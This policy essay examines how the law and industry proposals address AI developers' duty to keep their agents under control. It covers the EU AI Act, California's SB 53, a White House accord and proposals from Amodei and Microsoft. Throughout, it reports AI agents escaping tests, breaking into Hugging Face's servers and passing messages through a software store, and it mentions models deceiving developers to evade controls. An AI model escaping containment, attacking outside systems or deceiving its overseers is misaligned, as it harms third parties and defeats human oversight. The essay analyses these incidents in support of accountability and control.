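A developer that knows its agents can get into a hospital's records has to do something about it, whether or not the law requires it. Similarly, a factory owner who locks the fire exits wrongs the workers even in a country with no fire code, because the locked doors endanger them. If there is a code and he provides the two exits it requires, but knows that smoke from the boiler room would fill both, he still has to do something about the boiler room.

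According to the same commentary, a company cannot justify harm by doing good elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion for societal resilience may do a lot of good, but it does not entitle OpenAI to run a badly contained test.

The Guiding Principles are not a treaty and create no new legal obligations. They also cover only human rights. An agent that wrecks a hospital's records threatens patients' health and privacy, but one that copies a software firm's code may not violate anyone's human rights. The duty of control covers both cases because it comes from exposing other people to danger.

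Under Principle 24, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. For a frontier developer, loss of control is therefore among the first harms to address.

Governments should check from time to time whether their laws are still adequate. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, mainly punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission. If an AI agent breaks into a computer during a test and nobody at the company meant it to, it is doubtful that anyone has committed that crime. The victim can sue, but only after the damage is done.

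### What the law requires now

The European Union has the most demanding law in force. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which supplies the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess the risk of losing control, and must keep assessing and adding safeguards until the risk is acceptable. Under the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), measures will often need to be at least state of the art to count as appropriate.

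According to the law firm BCLP, a company must also send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market, and must report serious incidents afterward. The deadline is two days if a model has irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The code's main weakness is that each company proposes its own definition of "acceptable" risk, although it has to justify that definition to the AI Office. A regulator with enough experts could reject a bad definition, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

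Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For Anthropic, at its third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. Losing the European market would hurt much more, so the power to restrict sales is probably the stronger deterrent. But Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a company can reply that it has shut down the offending model and now uses a different one (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

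California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires less. Amodei, whose company supported it, calls it transparency legislation. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send California summaries of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't give the state power to block a model.

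Its definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter.

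### Whether Europe's law covers a test

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence under European law because their agents broke out during tests. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service, as Apollo Research notes in its work on internal deployment. On a literal reading, a company could lose control of many agents in a test without breaking the Act.

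The Commission reads the law differently. It told Soares that a company's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the first large training run. Both sides can cite Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory text. Under that recital, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, but the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models that a company uses before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping.

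The phrase "sole purpose" could matter a great deal. One of Anthropic's break-ins involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which the company later released, so the Commission can argue that the test was part of preparing a product. OpenAI never intended to release its persistent research model, so it has a better claim to the exemption, even though that model's agents did more damage. But OpenAI ran hacking tests partly to learn which safeguards its products would need.

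Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. This suits a toaster but not an AI agent, which is more likely to harm people outside the laboratory before it is released.

The Commission has moved cautiously. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission might treat the break-ins as a failure to assess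 risk during internal research. The companies may object that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could fine anyone.

OpenAI has less excuse for failing to report. According to Soares, its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library, and Brussels has acknowledged that the company did not submit the report the Act required. If the Act did require that report, at least some of its duties already apply to models in testing.

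The companies are entitled to argue that the Act does not cover their tests. But whether or not the agents were part of a research project, they attacked Hugging Face's real servers. A company that wins this argument can no longer cite compliance with the Act as evidence that its tests are under control.

### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. The White House (2026) proposed a national policy framework for AI, but it was still only a proposal in July. The administration's main response to the break-ins was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Its signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

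Mascellino describes the four layers of control and audit that the signatories accepted:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
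- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Banks divide the work in a similar way, and the design is sensible. If OpenAI had followed it in June 2026, the internal team might have asked why agents were exchanging messages through a software store. But none of the four layers sets a level of danger at which work must stop, or gives an outsider the power to stop it. If the auditor reports that the controls are failing and the board committee does nothing, the accord offers no further recourse.

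Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to Basu, compared it to "a constitution". The first description is fair, because the signatories made a public promise. But unlike a constitution, the accord creates no new legal requirements, so nobody can go to court over a violation.

The most useful sentence in the accord may be "We believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", quoted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). None of the six signatories can now say that safety is only the government's job. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start", but David Sacks treated the matter as settled because the companies were "accepting responsibility". Under the Guiding Principles, the government still has a separate duty to protect people if a company breaks its word, even when the companies accept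 their own duty.

### What the proposals would leave to companies

Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In June he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that outside testers examine them for four dangers, including loss of control, after which the government could block a model's release. By November he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. This matters because the 2026 break-ins happened during training and testing, when a power to block releases would not have helped.

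Amodei's five principles for legislation are risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing for the whole industry. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents. They would still design their own controls and choose who inside the company can stop a system, but they could no longer go ahead when an outside authority judged the danger unacceptable. To prevent favouritism, he wants the authority's decisions to follow a defined administrative process.

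Microsoft made its own proposal on 8 December. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *AI safety can't wait* that "AI must remain under human control" (Smith, 2026). In *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026), he describes the industry as having created "a system that no one within it controls". Each company, including Microsoft, still controls what it builds, even if no one controls the race as a whole.

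*Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft wants Congress to pass an AI safety law in the first half of 2027. Under the law, the government would test frontier models and could halt the release of any it considered too dangerous. Cloud providers would have to know which customers were using AI models. The law would bar private companies from building AI applications designed to break encryption and from letting AI improve itself autonomously with unlimited computing power.

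The ban on self-improvement is weaker than it sounds because it refers to unlimited computing power, which no company has, and to improvement "without meaningful human oversight". A company with a million chips and one overworked supervisor might claim to comply. Lawmakers would have to specify how much computing power is too much and what the supervisor must be able to do.

Microsoft would also exempt open-weight models from government testing, to spare smaller developers rules they could not meet. That concern is reasonable, but a threshold based on what a model can do would protect small developers without exempting powerful open-weight models, which nobody can recall after publication.

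In *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, Endicott (2026) accuses the company of double standards and of backing rules that would make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. The exemption for open-weight models is some evidence against the charge about rivals. If Microsoft does have a double standard, it should start following its own rules, but its hypocrisy would not make them bad rules.

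The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would leave companies the least freedom. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise existing AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

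| Proposal | Who could stop a dangerous model | What companies would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | How much risk to accept, and whether to continue |
| Microsoft's plan | The government, before release | Most training and internal use |
| Amodei's principles | The government, before release or during training and internal use | How to build and control models that the government allows |
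| Sanders and Casar's bill | The law itself, by forbidding certain systems | How to build and control the systems that remain legal |

Amodei's version fits the duty of control best, because it would let someone outside the company intervene before release. The case for a ban depends on whether anybody could control the systems it covers. If nobody could, developers already have a moral duty not to build them, and a law would only enforce that duty. A ban that ended once a developer had shown adequate control would match the duty more closely than a permanent ban would.

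### Whether the industry should set its own pace

Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but still should not decide how fast the industry moves. He says Amodei's September proposals would all benefit Anthropic, for instance by requiring its rivals to adopt tests and audits it already has, and would be open to revision whenever they hindered the company.

Karpf's best argument is about embedded evaluators, who lack the government backing that lets bank supervisors do their job. The government requires banks to admit supervisors and can impose severe fines. He also notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and one whom the industry pays that much depends on the industry. Karpf compares this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy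 company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

Amodei now accepts part of this. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can endanger the public. But Karpf's objection also applies to laws that AI companies help to write, because a law that binds every company can still suit one of them more than the others.

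A company's proposal deserves more trust from legislators if it would burden the company itself, though they should still check the details. Requiring embedded evaluators would burden Anthropic very little, because it already has them. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would burden it more, since that is at least four times as long as its own 14-day wait. Smith's suggestion that the most advanced computing might belong in a national laboratory by 2029 or 2030 would apply to Microsoft as well.

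Lawmakers also need advice from people who do not work for AI companies, as Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton. This is a good reason to pay public experts well, since a government that can't understand a company's risk report will end up asking the company to explain it.

### Whether strict rules would hand China the lead

Opponents of strict rules say the rules would delay American companies while Chinese companies caught up. The most powerful AI systems might then belong to companies that answer to an authoritarian government, and the delay would not have made Americans any safer.

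The risk of losing the lead to China is a serious objection to some rules. If the United States stopped all advanced AI development for ten years and China did not, China would almost certainly take the lead. But that risk is a weak objection to requiring a company to name the person who can stop a test, or to report a break-in within five days. Better protection for model weights would even help preserve an American lead, because a rival that steals a finished model does not have to train its own.

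The objection is also weaker against a government than against a company that slows down alone, because Congress, unlike Anthropic, can decide which chips China may buy. Amodei wants to combine domestic regulation with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He would also block Chinese access to data centres abroad and crack down on distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another.

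These measures would protect Anthropic from competitors, as Karpf might point out, and they have other disadvantages. Restricting chip sales gives China a reason to make better chips. It may also make Chinese leaders less willing to cooperate on safety, which Amodei also wants. Governments may still decide that the time gained is worth it, but they should then use that time for safety work, because a longer lead doesn't protect anyone if companies use it to build a system they cannot control.

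### What only governments can supply

Companies can share safety research and incident reports without much legal risk. Agreeing on when to release their products is riskier, because American antitrust law generally forbids rivals to restrict output together. A safety motive may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

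Four AI companies that agreed to wait 90 days between models might violate antitrust law. Congress could change that by permitting agreements on specified safety measures. The Defense Production Act is a precedent. It can protect companies from antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. Supervision matters because companies could easily turn an agreement to delay dangerous models into one to keep prices high or newcomers out.

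Even a legal agreement needs someone to penalize companies that break it. In the example of Alder and Birch, each company gained two points by rushing, whatever the other did. A penalty worth more than two points would make waiting the better choice for both, even if neither trusted the other. The penalty would have to be larger if the regulator caught only some offenders. The EU's fines look small by this measure. If a company expected a six-week delay to cost it $7.85 billion, a fine of $2 billion would not persuade it to wait.

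A national regulator has no authority over a foreign company that does no business in its country, so the largest dangers also require agreements between governments. Progress so far is modest. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in September that she would bring the leading companies together to discuss the pace of AI. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline would not slow AI development, but small agreements sometimes come before larger ones. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in August.

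An agreement to limit AI would need a way to check that each side was keeping it. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah, checking what left the gates. AI is harder to inspect because someone can send a model out of a building over a network. Inspectors could instead look for the large data centres that companies use to train the most advanced models, which are hard to hide. This would work less well as researchers learned to train powerful models with fewer chips.

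### What a company owes in the meantime

No company can supply any of this alone. But when the law is weak, a company has to do voluntarily some of what a good regulator would require.

A company can apply the strictest rules it faces to all its work. If it already reports serious cybersecurity breaches to EU officials within five days, it could send the same reports to American officials, and treat a break-in during a test like any other break-in. This would cost little and would reduce the harm from gaps in the law.

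The company should also make its promises specific enough to enforce. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false claim that independent evaluators can see every training run is much easier to challenge than a vague claim to care about safety. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the commission, as saying it could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. A company that wants the public to trust its promises should welcome stronger enforcement.

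A company should lobby in private for the same rules it supports in public. If its chief executive calls for mandatory testing while its lobbyists try to weaken the bill, the company is helping to keep the law weak and has little reason to complain about it. Publishing the amendments it requests would let outsiders check whether they match its public position.

Finally, under Principle 22, a company that has caused harm should help to put it right without waiting for a court order. If an agent locks a hospital out of its records, the developer should help to restore them, pay for the damage and explain what changes it has made. It could set money aside for claims now and let an independent person decide them.

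### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments do not always want companies to keep control of their AI systems. Anthropic asked the US government to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of government contracts.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). Anthropic asked the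 full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's worry is reasonable, because a general cannot rely on software that a company may alter or switch off during an operation. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Most people would not want a private executive to make that decision, even if they agreed with his choice.

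But a developer needs to be able to influence its models to meet its duty of control. It uses that ability to correct a fault, withdraw a dangerous version or retrain a model that has learned to deceive people. If governments treat this ability as a defect in a supplier, companies will have a reason to give it up, and the contract will conflict with the duty.

Better terms could meet most of the government's concern. Anthropic could supply a fixed version of the model to run on military computers, and agree not to change or disable it without the military's consent. The military would then control the off switch and take on most of the duty that comes with it, including naming people who can notice a fault and stop the system in time. Anthropic would still have to test the model beforehand, disclose what it found and warn the military about any fault it discovered later. Courts and legislators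 would need to oversee both sides, because neither a general nor a chief executive should be able to secretly remove a model's safeguards.

These terms would not settle what the military may use the model for. Anthropic would breach its duty by supplying a system for a use in which it believes nobody could control the system, even if the customer is a government and the use is legal. Anthropic may decline to sell, and the government may buy from someone else. Under Principle 6 of the Guiding Principles, states should encourage the companies they buy from to respect human rights. A government that penalises a supplier for asking how it will use a model gives other suppliers a reason not to ask.
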